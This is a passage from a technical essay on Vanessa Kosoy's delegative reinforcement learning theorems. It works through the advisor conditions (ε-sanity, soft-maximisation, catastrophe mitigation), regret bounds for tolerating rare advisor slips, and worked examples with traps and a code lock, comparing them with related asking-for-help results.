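With θ = 0.001, this solves the small example. Action a has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the second hypothesis, and b has the same probability under the first, so neither passes and the agent delegates. The advisor almost certainly picks the harmless action, and the agent discards the wrong hypothesis and takes the right action from then on. The probability of entering the trap falls from one half to one in a billion.

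The repair also restores the step in Kosoy's proof that shows that the agent's own actions are safe. As long as the true hypothesis survives, an action that passes has probability above θ under that hypothesis. Every unsafe action has probability at most δ, so the action must be safe.

However, θ must be clearly smaller than ε. A hypothesis can now block an action while giving the advisor up to a θ chance of taking that action, so the agent learns less from watching the advisor than when that chance had to be zero. For small ε, the calculation from the original proof guarantees an information gain per delegation of about 0.37 · ηε if θ is zero, 0.22 · ηε if θ is a tenth of ε, and 0.043 · ηε if θ is half of ε. With θ at half of ε, the agent may need almost nine times as many delegations as with θ at zero. If θ equals ε, the guaranteed gain is zero.

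The designer must also know where the gap is, and a single threshold θ has to fit every state. Suppose the advisor is an operator who makes a fatal error in 1 per cent of emergencies and, in routine work, takes the best action only once in a thousand cases. The threshold must be at least 0.01 for the emergencies and below 0.001 for the routine work, so no single value works. A separate threshold for each state would help, but the designer would then have to know the advisor's error rate in each one.

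The threshold also prevents the agent from taking safe actions that the advisor rarely takes. This doesn't affect the bound as long as some optimal action stays above ε, because the agent's plans use only such actions. But it matters if the advisor seldom thinks of the best action. For example, a surgeon may use the best technique in one operation out of 10,000 and make a fatal error in one out of 1,000. Any threshold low enough to allow the technique also allows the error. Under the original condition, which rules out such errors, the technique's rarity would only have slowed the agent down.

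The agent must apply the threshold to each hypothesis separately. If it averaged the advisor's probabilities over its two hypotheses, both actions in the example would have a probability of one half and pass any sensible threshold. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) describes a related failure in a common method for keeping an agent close to a trusted policy, which penalises behaviour that the policy would be unlikely to produce. If the agent has only a Bayesian predictive model of the trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent, because behaviour can be unlikely under the real policy without being unlikely under a model that averages over several candidate policies.

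The agent could also do without θ. Each of Kosoy's hypotheses includes a full table of where actions lead, so the agent could calculate which actions are unsafe under that hypothesis. It could then delegate whenever the proposed action is unsafe under any surviving hypothesis, whatever the advisor's probability of taking it. In the example, this rule leads to the same single delegation. The designer would no longer have to know the gap, but the gap would still have to exist, because the agent learns from a delegation only if the advisor takes good actions noticeably more often than fatal ones.

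### How rare slips would have to be

These repairs make the agent's own actions safe, but not the ones it delegates. Each delegation now carries a risk δ of entering a trap, and the agent has to delegate often. The following estimate of how small δ must be is an order-of-magnitude sketch, not a published theorem. It drops constant factors and assumes the worst case, in which every slip loses all future reward.

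In Kosoy's proof, the number of delegations is about ln N/(ηε), so the total risk from slips is about δ · ln N/(ηε). The discard threshold η shrinks with the horizon like (1−γ)^(1/4), and so does the regret bound. If slips are to add no more than about (1−γ)^(1/4) to the regret, then

δ ≈ ε · (1−γ)^(1/2) / ln N

For ten hypotheses and ε = 0.01, this gives the following values.

| Horizon in rounds | Delegations | Total risk from slips | Highest acceptable δ |
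|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 23,000 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹⁰ | 73,000 | 0.003 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10¹² | 230,000 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

An agent that plans a hundred times further ahead needs an advisor who enters traps ten times less often. Such an agent delegates more, because it is more cautious about discarding hypotheses, and it also aims for a smaller total loss. Kosoy's phrase that δ should be far smaller than ε leaves out this important dependence on the planning horizon. At the longest horizon in the table, δ must be about 2 million times smaller than ε.

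The regret bound in the worked case is 0.15 at 10¹² rounds, with at most about 416,000 expected delegations. A designer who lets slips add another 0.15 can allow a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the value in the table. If each slip destroyed only 1 per cent of the remaining value, the limit on δ would rise by another factor of a hundred. Even so, one fatal error in several million decisions is a severe standard for a person, as measured human error rates will show.

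The agent could nevertheless become much safer than its advisor. With δ = 4 × 10⁻⁹, an advisor who made every decision over 10¹² rounds would slip about 4,000 times, and a single slip can be fatal. The repaired agent delegates only 230,000 times and then relies on what it has learnt, so its total risk from slips is about one in a thousand. By this estimate, the advisor needs to be this reliable only during training, which is much shorter than the agent's working life.

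### What no algorithm could avoid

The coin toss in the small example is a defect of one particular test, but some loss remains whatever the agent does. Let d be the probability that an agent delegates its first move there. With probability 1−d it acts alone, and since it must choose in the same way in both environments, its chances of a fatal choice in the two add up to 1−d. If it delegates, the risk is δ in each. The two probabilities of entering the trap on the first move therefore add up to

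(1−d) + 2δd

which is at least 2δ if δ is no more than one half. In at least one of the environments, the regret is δ or more. An agent that delegates once achieves this minimum, so 10⁻⁹ is unavoidable and the other 0.499999999 is the algorithm's fault. But a longer horizon does not reduce the minimum. With a fixed rate of slips, no algorithm can learn these environments in the strict sense, in which regret shrinks to zero.

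When the advisor seldom does anything useful, the minimum is higher. Bring back action c, which earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the advisor picks the right action with probability ε, the fatal one with probability δ, and c otherwise. Seeing c tells the agent nothing, because it is equally likely in both environments. The agent can guess, forgo the reward by taking c forever, or delegate until the advisor picks something else. If δ is below ε, delegating is best, and the agent then enters the trap with probability

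δ/(ε+δ)

With ε = 0.01, that probability is one in ten million for δ = 10⁻⁹, one in eleven for δ = 0.001, and one half for δ = 0.01. In the last case, the advisor behaves identically in both environments, which *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rules out as hopeless.

The two-environment example also shows that the proof may require a much more reliable advisor than the problem does. In that example, the advisor's slip rate can be as high as 10⁻⁵ while the risk stays at 0.001. For two hypotheses at a horizon of 10¹² rounds, the sketch requires a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, some 700 times stricter. Part of the difference arises because Kosoy's bound must cover every possible pair of hypotheses, including pairs that take more delegations to tell apart. It is unknown how much a better proof could relax this requirement.

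Some sets of hypotheses force any algorithm to ask often. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described N hypotheses about a human and N decisions, each potentially catastrophic. On each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one unknown decision it alone is right, so the agent must ask about all N. If the advisor enters a trap with probability δ each time it is asked, the total risk is about Nδ, which is 1 per cent for a thousand hypotheses and δ = 10⁻⁵. Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought such a collection of hypotheses "preposterous" in the real world, where most wrong models would soon make other mistakes.

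Even perfect advice is not always enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can question a mentor, the paper's word for the advisor. If the mentor might follow any policy that calls for similar actions in similar situations, then any algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. The paper's agent succeeds only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class. The finite list of hypotheses plays the same role in Kosoy's theorem.

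### Proofs that tolerate slips

If a fixed slip rate rules out vanishing regret, a proof that allows slips must either assume that the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon grows, as the soft-maximiser theorem does, or compare the agent with its fallible advisor instead of the best possible policy.

Cohen and his co-authors take the second course in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Their imitator underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. In the two-environment example, it might use the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns, which is 10⁻⁹ for both a and b, so it asks with probability 0.999999998. Its chance of entering the trap on the first move is about two in a billion, half from its own choice and half from a slip by the demonstrator. The imitator is therefore very unlikely to choose an action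 that has a tiny probability in one model, whereas Kosoy's test fully permits that action.

The main theorem limits how probable any event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. Requests for help also quickly become rarer. The demonstrator may behave randomly, so the theorem covers ordinary lapses, provided that the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates. Kosoy explained that the assumptions differ because the aims differ. An imitator only has to reproduce the advisor's behaviour, while her agent is meant to achieve near-optimal results that the advisor does not.

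That difference matters over long periods. A demonstrator who risks a fatal slip of 10⁻⁹ in each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of being trapped within a million rounds, and the theorem gives real protection over that period. Over 10¹² rounds, the demonstrator is virtually certain to be trapped, so the theorem does not prevent the imitator from entering the trap too. A delegative agent with a working safety test would have stopped depending on the demonstrator long before then.

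Plaut and colleagues account for the risk by defining each round's payoff as the probability of surviving it, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of surviving to the end. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. They prove that regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of them. The proof does not require the mentor to be safe. If every action the mentor chooses carries a risk of 10⁻⁹, the mentor survives a billion rounds with probability 0.37, and the agent only has to come close to that. Over 10¹² rounds, both survival probabilities can be practically zero, which makes the regret practically zero too.

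The mentor in this model follows a fixed policy and always does the same thing in the same situation. The theorem therefore allows for a mentor with imperfect judgement, but does not directly describe one who knows the right action but occasionally takes the wrong one by accident.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from survival to reward, in worlds with infinitely many states. It again compares the agent with a mentor who may be suboptimal. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's agent can do better than such a mentor and reach asymptotically optimal reward, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action.

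## Two weaker conditions: rare errors and approaching catastrophes

Cohen, like Plaut and colleagues, allows for a fallible helper by comparing the agent's performance with the helper's. Kosoy used a harder standard, comparing the agent with the best policy for the true environment. In 2017 she proved two theorems showing that an agent can meet this standard even if its advisor sometimes loses long-run value. One covers an advisor who may take any action, as long as actions that lose long-run value are extremely unlikely. The other covers an advisor who is too slow or too ignorant to stop an approaching catastrophe.

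### Errors that become rarer the more they cost

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains the theorem about improbable errors. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from what they do, and the name fits because only the advisor sees the reward.

Let t be the horizon, so that 1−γ is about 1/t. Let L(a) be the value that action a loses, on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best action available at that moment. Kosoy's condition is that in every situation, and for every action a,

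P(a) ≤ e^(−β·L(a)) · P(a*)

where P gives the advisor's probabilities and a* is the advisor's most likely action. An advisor who meets this condition is a soft-maximiser, and a larger β means a more discriminating one. With β = 100, an action that loses 1 per cent of the value can be at most 0.37 times as likely as a*, and an action that loses 10 per cent at most 0.000045 times as likely. These are upper limits, so a more careful advisor satisfies the condition too.

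The advisor doesn't need to give any action zero probability. In the ε-sane version, a one-in-a-billion chance of a slip let every action pass the agent's safety test. This agent instead calculates each action's expected loss, averaged over the surviving hypotheses, and delegates unless some action's expected loss is below 1/(β·t^(1/3)). An action that is fatal under a plausible hypothesis fails this test even if the advisor might take it by accident.

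By the theorem, regret shrinks to zero if the advisor is a soft-maximiser under every hypothesis and β grows faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon lengthens. The list of hypotheses may be infinite. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many actions and observations, even if what happens next depends on the entire history, whereas the ε-sane theorem covers only Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

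### Trap, idle and good

In the comments under the post, Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. One leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The other two affect only the current round's reward, which is 0 for idling and 1 for the good action. The agent doesn't know which action has which effect, so it starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the effects.

With a horizon of t = 10⁶ rounds and β = 10⁴, idling once loses one round in a million, so its loss L is 10⁻⁶ and the exponent β·L is 0.01. The good action must therefore be about 1 per cent more likely than idling. The trap loses everything, so its L is 1, its exponent is 10,000, and its probability is at most about e^(−10000), which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

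This advisor may pick the good action only 50.25 per cent of the time and idle otherwise, earning just over half the attainable reward when acting alone. But it must avoid the trap more reliably than any person or machine has ever done anything. Both results follow from the same parameter, β. Entering the trap loses a million times as much reward as one idle round, so the exponent is a million times larger. Under this formula, an advisor with even a slight preference in routine choices must have an extreme aversion to disaster.

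Real people are unlikely to err in this pattern. Suppose an operator enters the trap once in a billion decisions and otherwise picks the good action 99 times out of 100. The routine choices alone would allow a β of about 4.6 million, but the trap probability limits β to about 21, because e^(−21) is below one in a billion. The condition depends on the advisor's worst kind of error, so this excellent operator fails at β = 10⁴, while the barely competent advisor above passes. The threshold repair for slips, which sets separate limits on fatal and useful actions, would suit the operator much better.

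The agent in this example needs a β in the thousands because it cannot see the reward and has to learn which harmless action is better from the advisor's slight preference between them. A much smaller β would be enough for safety. With β = 30, an advisor that makes 100,000 decisions has only about one chance in a hundred million of entering the trap.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

A slight preference for one action over another takes many observations to detect, and halving the difference in frequency quadruples the number needed. In Kosoy's proof, the information that the agent can count on from each delegation likewise grows with the square of the expected loss that made it delegate.

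A commenter under the post reconstructs the exponent from this trade-off. Suppose the agent acts alone whenever its expected loss is below 1/(β·t^(1/x)), where the designer chooses x.

- Acting alone for about t rounds then costs at most t · 1/(β·t^(1/x)), which is t^(1−1/x)/β.
- Each delegation yields information of order t^(−2/x), so the agent delegates about t^(2/x) times. A delegation costs about 1/β on average, because the advisor rarely takes actions that lose much more than that. The total is t^(2/x)/β.

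The larger loss comes from delegation at x = 2, where it is t/β, and from the agent's own errors at x = 4, where it is t^(3/4)/β. The larger of the two losses is smallest at x = 3, where they are equal at t^(2/3)/β. This shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

The agent may also discard the true hypothesis, because it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3). With N hypotheses, this risk adds at most (N−1)/t^(1/3) to the average regret. If β grows in proportion to t, the whole bound shrinks like t^(−1/3). In raw rewards, the loss is of order t^(2/3), the rate given earlier for Kosoy's first version.

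The three-action example shows why β has to grow strictly faster than t^(2/3). If t = 10⁶ and β = t^(2/3) = 10⁴, the agent's threshold is 10⁻⁶, the value of a single round. The agent delegates once and sees the advisor take one action, which is almost certainly not the trap. That action is good or idle with about equal probability, so its expected loss is about half the threshold. The agent in the proof therefore stops delegating and repeats that action in every later round, since either of the other two could still be the trap. Because it never sees the reward, it can't learn whether the action is good or idle, and about half the time it idles forever.

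With β = 10⁵, the threshold is a tenth of one round's value, and the agent keeps delegating until it is at least 90 per cent sure. The advisor's preference for the good action is now about 10 per cent, so about 350 delegations are enough.

A more patient agent, which kept delegating until it was 98 per cent sure, would succeed even at β = 10⁴. It would need about 75,000 delegations on average and would lose roughly 6 per cent of the attainable value, compared with the advisor's 50 per cent. Kosoy's general bound is far more pessimistic. For three actions and six hypotheses, the constant in front of t^(2/3)/β is about 357. Even if β equals t, the bound on average regret drops below 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about 5 × 10¹⁰ rounds.

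### The best action must be the most likely one

Applying the condition to a* gives P(a*) ≤ e^(−β·L(a*)) · P(a*), which holds only if L(a*) = 0. The advisor's most likely action, a*, must therefore be optimal in every situation. Under ε-sanity, by contrast, the advisor may take an optimal action in as few as one case in 10,000.

An advisor might idle 60 per cent of the time, pick the good action 40 per cent of the time and never enter the trap. It would be ε-sane with ε = 0.39, but would not be a soft-maximiser for any positive β.

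The extra demand on the advisor makes up for the agent not seeing the reward. Suppose the agent sees the advisor press one button 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. If advisors could have bad habits, the agent could not tell whether the advisor presses the first button more often because it is better or just out of habit. An agent that sees rewards can try both buttons, since neither is fatal, and compare the results. Kosoy's second version makes the reward visible, so it can allow an advisor who is usually unproductive.

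In a world without traps, the growth condition on β is mild. Kosoy considers environments where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. An advisor in such an environment might always be e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose an action with reward 1 as one with reward 0. This preference corresponds to β = t, which is more than the theorem needs. If the same environment also contains a trap, β = t limits the probability that the advisor enters it to about e^(−t), which is e^(−1000000) at a horizon of a million rounds.

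### Everitt's question about positive probabilities

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, asked Kosoy how this method can avoid traps when a soft-maximiser has a positive probability of entering one. She agreed that the probability is positive but said it goes to zero as the horizon grows, because β also grows. Everitt took this to mean that the advisor becomes more careful as the trap becomes more costly.

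A later comment in the thread contains a sharper version of the objection. If the advisor takes every action with positive probability, the agent will sometimes enter a trap, so its total loss in raw rewards should grow in proportion to time. Kosoy answered that this holds for one fixed policy run for longer and longer. A policy with a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a trap early loses about 1,000 rounds' reward on average over a million rounds and 100,000 over a hundred million, the same share in both cases.

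In her setting, both the agent and the advisor have a separate policy for each horizon. Suppose the chance of an early trap is 0.1 per cent at a horizon of a million rounds and 0.01 per cent at a hundred million. The expected loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds' reward, but its share of the total falls tenfold, so the regret shrinks even though the chance of a trap never reaches zero.

This resolves the mathematical objection, but the theorem then requires an advisor who becomes more reliable whenever the designer makes the agent plan further ahead. For errors of judgement this is plausible up to a point, since people tend to think harder when more is at stake. It is much less plausible for slips such as pressing the wrong key, because how far ahead the agent plans doesn't affect how accurately the advisor types.

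The opposite worry, also raised in the thread, is that an agent facing an infinitely bad outcome would always prefer to ask, however large the penalty for asking. Kosoy's scale excludes infinite losses, so the agent can accept a small enough risk of a trap and act alone. The number of delegations grows only like t^(2/3), so they take up a shrinking share of the horizon, and she notes that the proof is easy to adapt if each delegation carries a penalty.

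### When delay is already an unsafe action

ε-sanity has a consequence that is easy to overlook in a world where a catastrophe may strike at any time. Suppose that in every round there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys all future value, until someone removes the danger. An advisor who could remove it now but waits one round loses 0.1 per cent of the long-run value. A longer horizon does not make this loss negligible, as it would for a few wasted rounds, because it affects everything that comes later. Waiting is therefore an unsafe action, and so is any remedy that is slower or less reliable than the best one.

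An ε-sane advisor never takes unsafe actions, so it must already respond to the danger as well as anyone could. The agent would then have nothing to add when people most need help. In her October 2017 post on the sane advisor, Kosoy admits that the requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The requirement also made the theory unsuitable for studying how AI might avert catastrophes, which she describes as her ultimate interest.

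She addressed this the following month in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning). Her example of such a danger is the possible appearance of an unfriendly AI. She wanted a guarantee for an agent that can avert catastrophes its human operator could not avert alone.

### Dangerous states and safe states

Kosoy divides the ordinary states of the world into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is approaching, and safe ones, where someone has averted it for good. Her model also contains corrupt states, where advice and rewards stop being reliable.

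In a dangerous state, long-run value may be lost in two ways: with probability δ per round, anything may happen in the world, including the catastrophe, and with probability δ per decision, the advisor may take any action. Kosoy's proof here therefore tolerates actual advisor errors, but only in dangerous states.

The rest of the time, the definition applies as if the catastrophe could not happen. Waiting then does no lasting harm, because the remedy is still available in the next round, so the advisor may delay, or try useless things and undo them. But apart from slips, the advisor may not take a step that would cause irreparable harm even without the catastrophe. The advisor must also take the best policy's next step with probability above ε in every state.

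Let τ be the average number of rounds that the best policy needs to reach a safe state. The theorem states that the agent's regret is at most

C · (max(δt, 1) · (τ/t)^(1/4) + τδ)

The constant C depends on ε, the number of hypotheses and the safe part of the world, all of which Kosoy holds fixed.

The formula is easier to understand from the way she proves it.

1. She first considers the calmer world and gives it an artificial reward, which is 1 in safe states and at most one half in dangerous ones. Delay now shows up as regret.
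2. A version of the ordinary theorem bounds this regret by about (τ/t)^(1/4). This limits the agent's delay in reaching safety to roughly that share of the horizon, or t · (τ/t)^(1/4) rounds.
3. She then switches the catastrophe back on. Each round of delay carries a risk δ, so the delay adds a risk of about δt · (τ/t)^(1/4).
4. The remaining term, τδ, accounts for the risk during the time that even the best policy needs.

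Kosoy considers two conditions typical of the interesting cases. The catastrophe would probably occur many times within the horizon, so δt is much larger than 1, and the remedy takes only a small part of the horizon, so τ is much smaller than t. The bound then simplifies to C · δ · τ^(1/4) · t^(3/4).

This is small only if δ is well below t^(−3/4). At a horizon of 10¹² rounds, the theorem is therefore most useful for dangers that strike more often than once in 10¹² rounds but less often than once in 10⁹. A rarer danger would probably not strike within the horizon, and for a more frequent one the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

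### A lock with a hundred digits

In Kosoy's example, the agent must enter a code of n binary digits and confirm it. It can add a digit or delete the last one. Confirming the right code makes the world safe, and confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The catastrophe can also happen on its own, with probability δ in each round.

The advisor can recognise the right code but does not know how to find it. While the code is incomplete, the advisor adds and deletes digits at random. When the complete code is right, the advisor confirms it with probability ε and otherwise deletes the last digit. When it is wrong, the advisor confirms it only with probability δ.

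She sets the horizon to n⁶ rounds and δ to n⁻⁵. For a code of 100 digits, this gives the following figures.

- The horizon is 10¹² rounds, and δ is 10⁻¹⁰, so the catastrophe would strike about once in 10¹⁰ rounds.
- Someone who knew the code would need about 100 rounds, with a risk of roughly one in a hundred million.
- The advisor's random search would take about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, or 10³⁰, so the catastrophe is practically certain to come first.
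- With C set to 1, the agent's regret is at most 100 · (100/10¹²)^(1/4), which is about 0.32.

The agent is thus guaranteed to keep about two thirds of the attainable value in a world where the advisor acting alone would lose almost all of it. The guarantee improves slowly, since the bound on the loss falls as n^(−1/4), reaching 0.1 for a code of 10,000 digits.

The agent gets candidate codes from its hypotheses, one from each. Suppose there are ten candidates. The agent can enter a candidate itself, because the advisor might press any digit at that stage, and it delegates only the confirmation. With ε = 0.01, the advisor would confirm the right code once in a hundred attempts on average. If the advisor instead deletes a digit about 690 times in a row, the odds on that candidate fall to a thousandth of their original value, and the agent can move on. Even if the agent tries the nine wrong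 candidates first, this takes roughly 15,000 rounds, during which the probability of the catastrophe is about 1.5 in a million. The agent also has about a one in a thousand chance of giving up on the right code too early.

Kosoy compares the example to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent. In this comparison, a code corresponds to a plan that the advisor may approve or reject. The agent can carry out a long plan without losing track of it, and the advisor can judge the finished plan, but neither could avert the catastrophe alone.

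The shortlist of ten, however, contains most of the knowledge needed to open the lock. There are about 10³⁰ possible codes, and an agent that started with all of them as hypotheses would have as little hope of finding the right one as the advisor does. The theorem doesn't reflect this difficulty because it holds the number of hypotheses, N, fixed. In February 2018, *More precise regret bound for DRL* showed that regret grows at most like N^(3/2) in worlds without an approaching catastrophe. It leaves worlds with one to further work.

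### What the advisor must still do

The advisor no longer has to be fast, but must still recognise the right step often enough. An advisor who would never confirm the correct code does not meet the definition, however carefully they avoid the wrong ones.

Slips must also be very rare. In the lock example, the advisor may confirm a wrong code only once in 10¹⁰ attempts. The earlier estimate for slips allowed a rate about forty times higher at the same horizon. The theorem is stricter partly because it uses one number for both the advisor's slips, which do damage only in the rounds that the agent delegates, and the world's own danger, which is present in every round until someone removes it.

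The definition requires that in safe states the advisor never lose any long-run value, even by mistake, and never take an action that could lead out of the safe region. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic because she thinks it only requires that the agent can rearrange the world in a way the advisor would endorse, without destroying much of value. After the rearrangement, there must be no impending catastrophe that only the agent could prevent. The agent might even create other agents to look after the world and then cease to exist. The advisor's actions would then have no effect, so every advisor would count as perfect.

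Her argument works if the agent can make the world robust against human error as well as against the original danger. If an operator can still do irreparable harm with one wrong keystroke, the state is not safe in her sense, even when no catastrophe is approaching. The theorem also assumes that permanent safety is attainable, so it does not cover a danger that people can reduce but never remove, such as a small yearly risk of war.

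### How the three conditions compare

Kosoy's 2019 paper presents only the ε-sane condition. The table lists it alongside the two conditions from 2017 and omits constants from the bounds.

| | ε-sane advisor | Soft-maximiser | Advisor facing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed | only those that lose no long-run value | any, but exponentially rarer the more they cost | in dangerous states, delay and any action with probability δ; in safe states, as for an ε-sane advisor |
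| Optimality required | some optimal action has probability above ε | the most likely action is optimal | the best policy's next step has probability above ε |
| Environments covered | finite Markov decision processes; the agent sees the reward | any with finitely many actions and observations; the agent does not see the reward | finite Markov decision processes where permanent safety is attainable; the agent sees the reward |
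| Bound on regret | t^(−1/4) | t^(2/3)/β + N/t^(1/3) | max(δt, 1) · (τ/t)^(1/4) + τδ |

Only the catastrophe condition directly relaxes ε-sanity. In a world without dangerous states the two are essentially the same, and dangerous states only add to what the advisor may do. The soft-maximiser condition is weaker than ε-sanity in that it accepts an advisor with a trap probability of e^(−10000), but stronger in that it rejects the advisor who idles 60 per cent of the time. The second difference matters more for human advisors, because people often have unproductive habits, whereas no one could distinguish an error rate of e^(−10000) from zero.

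## When the advisor never takes a near-optimal action

An ε-sane advisor may waste nearly all of its actions, and the agent can still build a far better policy from the occasional good ones. But if the advisor never takes a good action in some state, the agent may have no safe way to discover one.

### How occasional good choices add up

A task might have ten stages, each with three buttons. One button moves the work to the next stage, one sends it back to the start, and one permanently destroys the equipment. The buttons are arranged differently at each stage. Completing the tenth stage earns a reward of 1, and the task starts again. The advisor never presses the destructive button, but at each stage it has only a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button that advances the work. Otherwise it sends the work back to the start.

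Starting over loses only a few rounds, so it is safe, and the advisor is ε-sane for every ε below 0.1. On its own, the advisor has to get ten presses right in a row, which takes about 11 billion rounds on average, or 350 years at one press per second.

An agent can learn the buttons one at a time. It delegates at stage one until the advisor happens to press the button that advances the task, which takes ten attempts on average. From then on, the agent presses that button itself. It does the same at each later stage. After about 500 rounds, it knows all ten buttons and can complete the task every ten rounds, although it has never seen the advisor complete it.

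Kosoy's general bound does not reflect how easy this is, because it grows with the number of hypotheses, and the buttons can be arranged in about 60 million ways. But the example shows the role of the minimum probability, which allows the advisor's good choices to be rare and scattered over many occasions but requires some at each stage.

### Why the probability cannot be zero

For Kosoy's own algorithm, the proof breaks down if ε is zero. A small example shows that every other algorithm fails too.

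The agent has two actions, a and c. Action a gives a reward of ½ and leaves the state unchanged. In the rich world, c gives a reward of 1 and also leaves the state unchanged. In the trap world, c gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The advisor always takes a.

This advisor is perfectly safe in both worlds, and in the trap world it is also optimal. It violates a condition only in the rich world, where c is the only optimal action and the advisor never takes it.

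Until the agent tries c, it sees the same things in both worlds, even if it delegates, because the advisor takes a in both. The agent must therefore use the same rule in both worlds to decide when, if ever, to try c. Let q be the average share of the discounted horizon that remains when the agent first takes c, with q = 0 if it never does.

- In the rich world, the agent earns ½ per round before that moment and at most 1 per round afterwards. The best policy earns 1 throughout, so the regret is at least (1−q)/2.
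- In the trap world, the agent earns ½ per round before that moment and nothing afterwards. The best policy earns ½ throughout, so the regret is q/2.

These add up to at least ½, so the regret is at least ¼ in one of the two worlds, however long the horizon. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between a and c, then sticks to that choice, has a regret of exactly ¼ in both worlds.

The unavoidable regret is smaller if the advisor's habitual action is nearly as good as the best one. If a yields a reward of 1−x instead of ½, the same calculation gives a regret of x(1−x), which is 0.09 for x = 0.1 and 0.0099 for x = 0.01. An agent that never tries c loses x in the rich world and nothing in the trap world, so when x is small, keeping to the advisor's action is close to the best any algorithm can do.

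### What a small ε costs

If the advisor instead takes c in the rich world with a small probability ε, the agent can delegate until it sees c. Delegating loses no reward in the trap world, because a is the best action there. In the rich world, the agent loses half the reward while it waits. With a horizon of a million rounds, its regret is about 0.0005 if ε is 0.001. If ε is one in a million, the regret is back at ¼, because the wait is typically as long as the horizon.

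This explains why Kosoy requires the horizon to exceed a multiple of 1/ε. Her bound on regret grows as the fourth root of 1/ε + |A|, and her limit on delegations grows as the ¾ power of the same sum. The table compares two advisors when there are two actions and two hypotheses, t̄ = 0, and the unknown constant C is set to 1. The middle two rows assume a horizon of 10¹² rounds.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.00001 | Increase |
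|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ε + Number of actions | 12 | 100,002 | 8,300-fold |
| Bound on regret | 0.0048 | 0.046 | about 10-fold |
| Scale of the limit on delegations | 14,000 | 12 million | about 900-fold |
| Shortest horizon that the corollary allows | 28 | 277,000 | 10,000-fold |

A longer horizon can make up for the less helpful advisor. The horizon must be 8,300 times longer to bring the regret bound back to 0.0048. The limit on delegations also rises 8,300-fold, so the advisor's share of the rounds stays the same.

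At a fixed horizon, the number of delegations grows more slowly than 1/ε because Kosoy also raises the discard threshold η, so the agent discards unlikely hypotheses sooner. In the table's example, η rises from 0.12 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

Both figures for delegations are generous limits. In the example with a and c, the agent discards the rich world after seeing the advisor take a 64 times if ε is 0.1, and about 446,000 times if ε is 0.00001. A person who answers one request a minute would need about an hour for the first and about 930 working days for the second.

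### How close to optimal is close enough

The 2017 and 2019 versions of ε-sanity differ in which actions count towards the minimum probability. The difference depends on how quickly the loss from a single action shrinks as the horizon grows.

An action that wastes one round's reward loses 1−γ, but one that postpones a reward of 1 by a round loses only (1−γ)², because the agent receives γ(1−γ) instead of 1−γ. At a horizon of a million rounds, (1−γ)² is one part in a trillion.

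Suppose a job pays 1 every two rounds, and the worker can collect the money in either round of each pair. An advisor who always collects in the second round loses (1−γ)² each time. Over the whole horizon, these losses add up to about half a round's reward, so their share of the total approaches zero as the horizon grows.

This advisor satisfies Kosoy's 2017 condition, which ignores losses of order (1−γ)² and smaller. Her proof has to account for these losses, but they add up to only order 1−γ, far below the main bound of order (1−γ)^(1/4). The same advisor fails the 2019 condition for every ε because it never collects at once, which is the only Blackwell optimal choice because it is better at every discount factor below 1.

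The 2017 version is more realistic for people, who seldom time everything exactly right, but its theorem gives only how regret depends on the horizon. The table's explicit formula for how a small ε increases regret comes from the 2019 theorem, which requires the stricter condition.

The condition cannot also ignore losses of order 1−γ, as the example with a and c shows. In the rich world, taking a once loses half a round's reward, which is a loss of this order. If the condition ignored such losses, an advisor who always takes a would satisfy it, but every algorithm would still have a regret of at least ¼ in one of the worlds. The agent may repeat the loss in every round, and there are about 1/(1−γ) rounds within the horizon, so losses of order 1−γ can add up to a fixed share of the total reward. Losses of order (1−γ)² add up to at most order 1−γ, which vanishes as γ approaches 1.

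### Actions outside the advisor's repertoire

The condition fails when no human would try the best action. A doctor may never prescribe a certain drug because it kills, or because nobody has thought of using it for that illness. An agent that only watches doctors cannot tell these two cases apart.

The theorem still gives some protection here if we make a small change to the setting. Under each hypothesis, we treat every action that the advisor never takes as leading to an inescapable state without reward. Kosoy used the same method in 2017 to keep the agent out of corrupt states. In the altered setting, the best policy uses only actions that the advisor sometimes takes. If the advisor takes those actions often enough, and none of its actions loses long-run value in the altered setting, the advisor is ε-sane there.

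If the advisor never takes a near-optimal action, the agent does almost as well as the best policy that uses only actions the advisor takes. It gets at least as much reward in the real world as in the altered one, where any action outside the advisor's repertoire gives no reward. Matching that policy is a higher standard than matching the advisor's score, as the ten-stage task shows, but the agent misses any reward the other actions would have added.

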